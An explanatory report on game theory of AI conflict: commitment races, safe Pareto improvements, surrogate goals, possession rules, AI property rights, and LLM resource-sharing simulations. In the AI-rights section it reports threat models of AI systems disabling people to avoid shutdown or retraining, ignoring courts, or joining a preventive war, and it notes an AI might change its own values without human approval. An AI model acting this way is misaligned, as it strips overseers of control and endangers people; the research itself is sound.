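Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other will do. With these payoffs, daring is better than swerving only if the other driver has less than a one in six chance of daring.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an agent in such a situation can gain by visibly giving up options, like the driver who locked the steering wheel at the one-lane bridge. This works only if the other driver sees it in time, and if both drivers lock their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

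### How a sensible agent can demand too much

Two agents each commit to demanding part of a prize of 100, without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise they fight and get nothing. One agent thinks the other will demand 30, 50 or 70, with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

| Its own demand | Chance that the demands are compatible | Average gain |
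|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 70 | 60% | 42 |

The agent therefore commits to 70. If its counterpart has the same beliefs, it also commits to 70, and both get nothing. Both calculated correctly, but each had put the chance of facing a demand for 70 at only 20%.

Agents are more careful when a fight would be more destructive. If each agent also loses more than 10 in a clash, demanding 50 becomes better than demanding 70. But an agent that is confident enough will take the risk anyway. If it puts the odds at 80, 10 and 10 per cent, demanding 70 is its best choice even when it would lose 100 in a clash.

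### Commitment races

An agent could avoid a clash by waiting to see the other's demand. But if the other has already committed to 70, its best option is to accept 30. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents that care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit as soon as possible, before they have thought or learned much. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to anyone who has committed first. Which commitment counts as first depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time, because a commitment can't influence an agent that hasn't learned of it.

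In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies, but they have slightly different definitions of bullying. Years later they meet and go to war. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If A can use the whole prize of 100 but B can use only 50 of it, the Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, they demand about 117 between them, and each thinks the other is being unfair.

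People seldom get into fights of this kind, but Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might do so more easily. A person can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. He wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure that supposedly forces agents to commit so fast. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

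Removing the time pressure might not prevent incompatible demands. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that an agent loses influence over a bargain if it waits to learn the other side's demand. Two agents that both refuse to take each other's demands into account are in effect playing Chicken, however long they have had to think. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones.

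Delaying every commitment would also have drawbacks. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the future is uncertain. For example, two agents that don't know which of them will become stronger might both accept an even split. Once they know, the stronger one has no reason to agree.

### Programs that read each other

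If agents act through computer programs that can read each other's code, each can make its choice depend on the other's program. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no agent can do better by submitting a different one. At the guarded junction, both agents could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, leave the junction open. Otherwise, guard it." Each then gets 8. An agent that submits anything else faces a guarded junction and gets at most 4.

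This solves the prisoner's dilemma because both agents prefer open access over mutual guarding. It doesn't solve Chicken or the division of a prize, because the agents still have to settle on the same program equilibrium, and one might give an agent 70 while another might give it 30.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how agents can commit to incompatible demands even when their programs read each other perfectly. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users, who each prefer a different slot. A user gets a payoff of 3 from meeting in their favourite slot, 1 from meeting in the other's favourite or in a third slot, and 0 if they don't meet. Each assistant thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its own user's favourite slot but yields to a program that never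 gives way. The best reply to that program is one that never gives way, so both assistants submit one and their users don't meet.

### Backing down after a clash

An agent could instead write a program that demands 70 but drops to 30 if the demands are incompatible. This prevents a fight, but a rival that expects it can demand 70 and be sure of getting it. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes a similar problem with looking at a rival's program before choosing one's own. If Alice learns that Bob looked at her program first, she can infer that he probably wanted to adapt to it, so she has a reason to demand more. Bob can foresee this and may prefer to commit without looking.

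Clifton suggests that agents make commitments in layers. If their first commitments clash, they try to settle the matter through a second bargaining process, then a third if that fails, and so on. Each layer gives them another chance to agree, but they can make incompatible demands there too. An agent that expects a good outcome from the second layer has less reason to moderate its demands in the first.

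The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to make concessions without rewarding the other side for demanding more. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100. A thinks a fair split is 60 for itself and 40 for B, and B thinks the reverse. A will accept 55 if B gets only 39, 50 if B gets only 38, and so on. B makes matching offers, and they meet at 35 each. This wastes 30 of the prize but avoids a fight. B can't gain by exaggerating what it considers fair. If B started from 70 while A kept to the same offers, B would get 32.5 instead of 35.

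DiGiovanni objects that an agent might refuse to take part. If it is confident that its rival will back down anyway, it may worry that a safer procedure would encourage the rival to demand more. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had stayed out.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Agents may find it hard to agree on one when they expect different outcomes. In Chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway has no reason to agree.

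A safe Pareto improvement benefits the agents however they would otherwise have played, so they don't need to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, both countries raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

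The countries instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, but to treat two competing demands as though they were as bad as war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies | What the countries actually get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
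| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that competing demands no longer lead to war. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise a country with an army could take advantage of one without.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by letting players pay each other. In a version of Chicken with one extra option, these payments let the players replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2 instead of −9, while a driver who dares when the other swerves still gets 5. If the players can also make contracts with outsiders that depend on the result, a safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly every game that isn't constant-sum.

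Making a clash less harmful can encourage agents to demand more. In the prize example with odds of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, an agent that would lose an extra 20 in a clash does best to demand 50. If an agreement removes that loss, it does best to demand 70, so clashes become more likely. To prevent this, the agents have to bargain as though a clash would still do as much harm. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, treats this as a central problem, because an agent will want to join such an agreement only if doing so doesn't lead its counterpart to demand more.

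DiGiovanni and colleagues study a version for programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program bargains as it otherwise would, but if the programs clash, it looks for an outcome that both accept and that is better for both. For example, two agents whose dispute would have set off a doomsday device might instead fight without one.

Agents might still insist on different fallback outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of fallbacks that can depend on the other program. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, those where neither side could gain without the other losing. In the meeting example, this guarantees each user a payoff of at least 1.

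The guarantee is weaker when agents can divide a prize however they like, because one agent might get nothing even if the agents waste nothing between them. In a clash over the prize of 100, it would remove the extra loss of 20 but wouldn't ensure that either agent got a share. The proof also assumes that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the published program needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages others to exploit it.

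### Surrogate goals

An agent can also try to make threats against it harmless by giving itself or its successor an additional goal that doesn't matter to the people or agents it serves. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in 2017. In Clifton's example, an AI treats a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. A rival can then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and carrying out that threat would do no real harm.

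The AI has to give in to both kinds of threat about equally often. If it took threats about clouds less seriously, rivals would go back to real threats, but if it took them much more seriously, rivals could demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that the AI should care only slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, just enough to make rivals threaten the surrogate goal instead.

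The agent may also need to adopt the surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. If it chose its demands first, it might demand too much because it would expect to face only harmless threats later. Developers might accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, since the AI might need to adopt one when nobody is available to approve the change.

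### Merging into one successor

Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for two agents building a joint successor with a compromise goal. If the successor controls both agents' resources, neither can later break the deal.

But the agents have to agree on a compromise before they merge, and they can make incompatible demands about that too. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one agent insists on a 50% share of the successor's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Merging would prevent either agent from breaking an agreement, but it doesn't help them reach one.

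Even if the agents agree on how to weight their goals, they may not get what they expect. Suppose agents A and B each want as much of the prize as possible, and their successor maximises 60% of A's share plus 40% of B's. The successor does best by giving everything to A. To get a 60–40 split, the agents would have to write that split into the successor's goal, or draw lots.

### Bargaining before the programs are known

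DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops the usual assumption that agents submit complete programs at the same time. It splits the interaction between two AI agents, Alice and Bob, at time T, when both first know which program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs exchange demands and policies for what each agent will do if they fail to agree. They either reach compatible demands, and the agents divide the resource, or lock in incompatible demands, and the agents follow those policies. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise fight rather than take less than half.

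Before T, the agents can do three things:

- **Commit** to limits on the program they will use, without necessarily choosing the whole program yet.
- **Open or close information channels** through which they learn about each other's commitments.
- **Prepare**, for example by thinking more or developing better ways to make commitments.

Alice might close her channel while she is developing a sophisticated program. If Bob knows that she can't see his commitments, he has less reason to commit to a high demand in the hope of influencing her. But Bob might close his channel for the same reason.

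The model doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that to reach one, they would need to predict each other's programs well, but may have a reason to avoid learning what those programs are, because an agent that looks at the other's program first may face a higher demand. Records of past behaviour may not help much with these predictions, since the agents may have faced lower stakes and held different beliefs at the time.

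Agents that reason in the same way might be able to coordinate without seeing each other's demands. If each knows that the other will make the same demand, then demanding 70 would get them nothing and demanding 50 would get them 50 each, so both choose 50. DiGiovanni doubts that this would work for all capable agents, because two of them could accept the same theory of rational choice and still describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. He doesn't conclude that clashes are inevitable.

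The model has only two agents, assumes all their commitments are credible, and leaves out private information. It explains how a clash could happen without hidden strength or broken promises, but it doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

### What agents would have to reveal

Programs that read each other need access to the actual code and some assurance that this code will make the decision. Agents that merge must be able to inspect their successor. Promises not to raise a demand are harder to verify, because the other side needs to know what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty. A rival might only need to check that the agent has changed its goal and handed the bargaining to an AI with the new goal.

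According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), this kind of transparency seems unattainable when people make the decisions in their own minds. The paper instead builds safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can check afterwards. In its example of a disputed seaway, the two sides play a substitute game that turns each original payoff v into 0.6v + 2, which is an improvement whenever v is below 5. Neither side has to reveal how it chose its move, because the other only needs to see whether it acted as promised. But detecting a broken promise helps only if the promise can be enforced or the side that broke it has something to lose by doing so.

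## Possession rules, repeated dealings and enforced rights

Agents can sometimes avoid a clash without making promises or reading each other's code. Two strangers who want the same train seat rarely fight over it, even if they share no goals and don't trust each other, because both can see who is already sitting there. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals seldom fight to the death over territory or mates. Hawk-Dove, the simplest game from this line of work, shows how a rule about possession can prevent fights.

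### Hawks and Doves

Pairs of agents meet at random and compete for a prize worth 40, such as a junction with room for only one. A Hawk fights for the prize, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. Two Doves share the prize or toss a coin for it. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 100. Each Hawk therefore gets (40 − 100)/2 = −30 on average from a fight. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

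| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays Hawk** | −30 | 40 |
| **Plays Dove** | 0 | 20 |

This is the game of Chicken with different numbers. It pays to be a Hawk when Hawks are rare and a Dove when they are common. If a fraction h of the agents play Hawk, the two strategies do equally well when:

−30h + 40(1 − h) = 20(1 − h)

This gives h = 0.4, so 40% of agents play Hawk, 16% of meetings become fights and the average payoff is 12. The average would be 20 if everyone played Dove, but a single Hawk among Doves would get 40 in every meeting, so others would have a reason to copy it.

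When the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize, the fraction of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by that loss. Worse injuries therefore lead to fewer fights. If the loss is 200, only 4% of meetings become fights, and the average payoff rises to 16.

### The holder fights, the newcomer yields

Suppose the agents instead follow a rule that whoever already holds the junction fights for it and a newcomer yields. Every meeting then pairs an agent that will fight with one that won't, so there are no fights. An agent that holds the junction half the time averages 20.

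No agent gains by being the only one to break this rule. A newcomer that fights gets −30 on average instead of 0, and a holder that offers to share gets 20 instead of 40. In general, if the prize is worth V and an injury means a loss of C, a newcomer that fights gets (V − C)/2 on average, so the rule is stable as long as C is greater than V.

If the prize is worth 120 and an injury still means a loss of 100, a newcomer gains 10 on average by attacking, so newcomers stop following the rule. Fighting is then the best choice whatever the other agent does. Agents average 10 each, although sharing would have given them 60 each.

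Patience can raise the value of a prize above this limit. A position that yields 4 per period is worth 40 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but 400 to one with a discount factor of 0.99. If an injury is a loss of 100 to either agent, only the less patient one will respect the holder's possession. Respect for possession may therefore be least reliable among patient agents competing for lasting positions, unless the injuries are lasting too.

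The holder doesn't have to be stronger than the newcomer or value the junction more. In this simple game, the opposite rule, under which a holder leaves whenever a newcomer arrives, would be just as stable, but nobody could then keep a position long enough to build anything there. To avoid fights, the agents need only some difference between them that both can see and interpret the same way.

### Who counts as the holder?

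If both agents think they are the holder, they both fight. When this happens in 10% of meetings, the average payoff falls from 20 to 15. If it happens in more than 16% of meetings, the agents would do better with the original mixture of Hawks and Doves.

In 1978 the zoologist Nick Davies reported that male speckled wood butterflies already occupying a patch of sunlight always beat intruders, usually within seconds. When he got two males to settle in the same patch, both behaved like owners and their contests lasted much longer. Later researchers questioned whether the butterflies follow a convention that the owner wins, since the most persistent males may end up as the owners.

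*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) describes how people settled who could mine where during the California gold rush, before California had laws about mining property. Miners' meetings decided how large a claim could be, usually by majority vote. A miner held a claim by marking it out and continuing to work it. Hirshleifer thought anarchy could be a stable order, and his examples of anarchy include both animal territories and disputes over mining claims.

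A possession rule protects whatever people or animals hold when it takes effect, however they got it. If one agent reaches ten junctions first, every later arrival has to yield at all ten. This unequal division can last because each newcomer does better by yielding than by fighting.

But if some agents are left with too little to live on, they have less reason to respect the rule. Suppose an agent with no junction starves, a loss of 80. Fighting gives it an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 180 (100 from injury and 80 from starvation), which averages −70. This is better than the −80 it gets by yielding, so it fights, even though the loss from injury is more than twice what the junction is worth.

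The rule also makes arriving first more valuable, so agents that would have fought over an occupied position may instead race to take an empty one.

### When agents meet again

At the guarded junction, each agent gets 8 per round if both leave it open and 4 if both guard it. An agent that guards alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. If they meet only once, both guard. If they meet repeatedly, each can leave the junction open until the other guards it, then guard it in every later round.

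An agent that keeps to this arrangement gets 8 in every round. If it breaks the arrangement, it gets 10 once and then 4 in each later round. With a discount factor of δ, it does at least as well to keep to the arrangement when:

8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. In general, δ must be at least G/(G + L), where G is what an agent gains in the round it cheats and L is what it loses in each round afterwards. Here G is 2 and L is 4.

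If the agents might never meet again, each should multiply its discount factor, δ, by the chance of another round. A patient agent with δ = 0.9 will cheat if that chance is 30%, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If an agent can guard alone for two rounds before the other notices, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.58.

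Repeated dealings make cooperation possible when δ is high enough, but both agents guarding in every round remains an equilibrium. The agents will cooperate only if each expects the other to.

The arrangement also depends on the victim being able to retaliate. Suppose an agent that guards alone has a probability q of shutting its rival out permanently, after which it gets 10 in every round. The condition becomes:

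δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − q))

When q is 1/2, δ has to be at least 2/3. When q is 2/3 or more, no discount factor is high enough, since even an extremely patient agent expects to gain by attacking. (A risk that the attack backfires would make it more cautious.)

An attack that only weakens the rival can have the same effect. Suppose the weakened rival's retaliation leaves the attacker with 7 per round instead of 4. Cooperation then requires a δ of at least 2/3, and if the attacker gets 8 or more, retaliation doesn't deter it at all. A long future supports cooperation only while both agents can expect to remain a threat to each other. Otherwise it can make fighting more attractive, as McBride and Skaperdas found when the loser of a fight dropped out of their game.

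### An outside enforcer

An outside enforcer can punish an attacker even after the victim has gone. A fine of more than 2 for guarding the junction makes leaving it open the better choice, whatever the other agent does. If the enforcer catches only half of those who guard, the fine has to be more than 4. Enforcement works even if the agents are impatient and never meet again.

The fine must be larger if an attack could permanently remove a rival. An attacker certain to succeed gains 2 in every round from then on, which is worth 20 when the discount factor δ is 0.9.

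Someone has to contribute the resources for this protection. In Boyce and Bruner's model, each player divides its resources between consuming them directly, growing corn, buying guns and contributing to shared security. Guns help a player keep its own corn and take other players' corn. Shared security also helps it keep its own corn, but makes other players' corn harder to take. If all players choose at the same time, nobody contributes to shared security.

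In this model, a king who taxes everyone to pay for protection can eliminate conflict. But a king strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Boyce and Bruner cite William the Conqueror, who sometimes took back land he had granted and sold it to a higher bidder. In 1215 about 2,000 armed nobles and knights forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited his power to tax and seize property. The king kept to the rules because his subjects could act together against him.

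The players can also do without a king if they commit resources to shared security before deciding how much to devote to guns. This works only if production is valuable enough, and a larger group needs more valuable production because each member is more tempted to leave the contributing to others. Even then, property may not be perfectly safe.

During the gold rush, miners helped each other keep claim jumpers off their land while there were only 5,000 to 10,000 of them. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, and protecting a claim became increasingly difficult. Courts later gave jumpers the same rights to the claims they had seized as the first holders.

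Irrigation farmers in fifteenth-century Valencia took turns watering. Each could start only when the previous one had finished, so each had a reason to watch for waste, and monitoring took little effort. A council of all the farmers could punish anyone who broke the rules, and no separate ruler held power over their water.

### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using ordinary private law to prevent a war between people and AI systems. They consider systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and could threaten humanity but would not be sure to win.

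Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who finds it pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will support the owner. The system therefore has a reason to disable people first, and people have a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. The AI systems' payoffs are listed first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

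| Without rights | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening punishment wouldn't deter the AI systems from attacking, because they already expect to lose everything. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

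They also doubt that a basic right to continued existence would be enough. Suppose people keep AI systems running but make them work mostly for human goals. The systems will obey only if they get more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone only if people get more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, since that is the amount to divide. If it were worth only 3,999, they couldn't both hold, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. And since any such protection requires people to give something up, they would be tempted to withdraw it later.

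Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose an honest deal is worth 3 to each side and no deal is worth 1. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so neither risks trading. If the victim can sue, a broken deal leaves each side with 2 after damages and legal costs. Each side then does best by keeping its word, whatever the other does.

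One such deal is worth far less than winning a war. But the two sides can fight only once, while they can trade indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000:

| With rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that is willing to trade. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so war remains an equilibrium too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

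Each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to trade. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side, attacking is better unless the other side is at least 91% likely to trade. If trade is worth 6,000, the threshold falls to 50%, and at 10,000 it is 17%. So a trade value just above 5,000 isn't enough to make peace likely. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while they are still too weak to be dangerous. People would give up some profit by doing so, which would make their intention to trade more believable.

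Guive Assadi, who makes a related case, said in an interview that giving AI systems property rights makes sense only if they have fairly consistent goals that last across different situations (Filan, 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). He didn't think Claude 4.5 Opus met that condition.

### How patient the traders must be

Discounting limits the value of even an endless series of deals, so adding more deals can't always make trade worth more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But with a discount factor δ of 0.999 per deal, trading forever is worth only 3,000, while an attack is worth 5,000. Trading forever is worth more than the attack only if δ is above 0.9994.

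How patient the agents must be depends on how often they trade. Hardly any agent would be patient enough with one deal a year, but with one a day they need an annual discount factor of only about 0.80. The calculation may also be too strict, since two sides at peace would presumably each keep the 3,000 they had from leaving the other alone. Trade would then have to add only 2,000, and a δ of 0.9985 per deal would be enough.

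Discounting must also account for the chance that trade will end. Filan (2025), in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggested to Salib that AI systems might become so strong that they would eventually take what people had, and that foreseeing this could set off a preventive war. Salib agreed that a predictable end to trade in the near future would probably cause a conflict now. His argument requires both sides to think that trade could continue indefinitely.

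### Would people have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein think people and AI systems could keep trading even after AI systems become better than people at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still gains by hiring Betty, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and use the chips for something more valuable.

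The argument fails if the AI system is short of something that people also need, such as energy. The system would gain nothing by hiring people if keeping them alive took more energy than it would use to do the work itself. Filan also pointed out that people's wages could fall below what they need to survive, and that a person's work might not be worth the effort of explaining the task. Salib accepted that both could happen. So even if trade produced gains, they might be too small to prevent an attack.

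Trade can't settle every dispute either. Salib suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union may have been rivals partly because only one country can dominate the world. If people and AI systems both want that kind of control, they can't both get it by selling each other vaccines and computing time.

Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. But countries at peace may trade more, so this doesn't show that trade prevents wars. A randomised experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. Israeli voters who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace, though the experiment didn't measure whether trading reduced fighting.

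### Who would enforce the rights?

In this proposal, the courts belong to the human side, which could refuse to enforce an AI system's contracts or tax away everything it earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily, because they would lose the benefits of doing business with them. If so, the value of future trade ultimately protects the AI systems' rights. Courts can make individual deals safe only while the two sides are at peace, which the courts can't guarantee.

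Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without courts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other often. He added that it relies partly on law, because a good reputation is little use to an AI system if its owner can legally empty the system's account.

An AI system could also use its property to become strong enough to ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems broad privacy rights or a right to copy themselves freely. Because a system that owns property can lose it, fines would give it a reason to comply, but only while it couldn't expect to win a fight against those collecting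 them.

### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another. They argue that the first AGI might act as a single player, even if it had millions of copies, as long as the copies shared its goals and could coordinate. But people don't act as a single player. By Salib and Goldstein's own account, a company that shuts down an AI system gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate. The company may therefore provoke a conflict that most people would rather avoid.

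With more players, each has to trust more partners. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each player, the other payoffs stay the same, and an attack by any player would ruin trade for all. A player then needs a 50% chance that all its partners will keep trading for trade to be worthwhile. If it has one partner that is 90% likely to keep trading, it should trade too. If it has ten such partners, who decide independently, the chance that all of them keep trading is only 35%, so it does better to attack.

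Additional players can also deter an attack. In the two-player game, an attacker that wins has nobody left to fear. If there are several strong players, the survivors can retaliate together, as an outside enforcer would. But like Boyce and Bruner's players, each would rather leave the defence to the others. They are more likely to deter an attacker if they have already committed forces to a joint defence and none of them expects a share of what the attacker takes.

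## What trained agents and language models do when resources are scarce

Most of the agents discussed so far are idealised and calculate their best move. Real programs learn from experience or from human writing, and they may miss an attack that would benefit them or ruin a resource they depend on. Researchers have tested such programs in small simulated worlds, first using agents that learned by trial and error and more recently using language models.

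### Learning to attack and exclude

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for this but has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. The agents were neural networks trained for 40 million steps, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

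In Gathering, agents fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. They also fired more often when a hit rival stayed away for longer, because the winner benefits from the loser's absence. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, worse injuries made fights rarer.

Far-sighted agents attacked more than short-sighted ones, because an agent that spends time aiming benefits only later. The exception was when apples grew back so fast that one agent couldn't collect them all, so it gained nothing by removing a rival.

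Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones. When the agents' scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, like the one at the guarded junction.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve such agents in a world where picking too many apples could destroy the supply. An apple has a 10% chance of growing back at each step if more than four others are close by, a 1% chance if there are only one or two, and no chance if there are none. An agent on its own learned to leave enough apples for the supply to regrow, but twelve agents together did not. As they got better at finding apples, they stripped whole areas bare. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

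The agents then learned to hit each other with their beams. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at once and the apples recovered. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, even as the agents attacked each other more and more. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more often.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested its apples sustainably, while the rest exhausted the apples on most of the map. When all the agents had beams, their harvests were more unequal on maps with walled areas that had a single entrance. The first agent to learn how to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time. On a map where one area was more fertile than the others, the other agents never caught up with the first.

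Fighting therefore kept the food supply from collapsing, but it didn't lead to the best available outcome. Late in training, an agent did better by attacking no matter what the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to attack. The average harvest would have been highest if seven of the agents had not attacked.

These agents started with no knowledge of the world and couldn't negotiate. Language models can read the rules, draw on what people have written about overfishing, and talk to each other. Researchers have also used them in the older games. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, language models write the policies that agents follow in Gathering.

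### Emptying the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each a month, or 50 tons in total, without shrinking the stock. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

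The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Of fifteen models, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the others never did. Several models used up the whole resource in the first month. Each agent in those runs got 20 units, but could have had 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

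An agent that wanted as much fish as possible would not have chosen this, unless it expected the others to empty the lake anyway. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they couldn't work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. The agents lasted significantly longer when the prompt told them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the prompt also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so they may have lasted longer partly because they didn't have to calculate it.

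Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, running each set-up three times. Large models could again sustain the lake with or without the extra sentence, and smaller ones failed without it. In groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 could lead GPT-4o-mini to behave more like DeepSeek-V3.

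### A small shortage

GovSim tests whether a group exhausts a resource, but the resource is equally plentiful in all three of its scenarios. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varies how scarce the resource is. Four copies of a model each manage an electricity user that has a surplus by day and runs short at night. After using its own surplus, each user still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round, or 11 kWh for the group. The agents can draw this from a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full.

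The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model in each condition. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't talk or see how much the others had withdrawn, and they didn't know how long the run would last. These conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled.

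| Most the reserve can refill per round | Group's need per round | How far the reserve fell below half full, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13–36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39–58% |

The ranges show the averages for the three models. In the harshest condition, the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs and then couldn't refill on its own. The same happened when the reserve refilled quickly but the agents needed correspondingly more.

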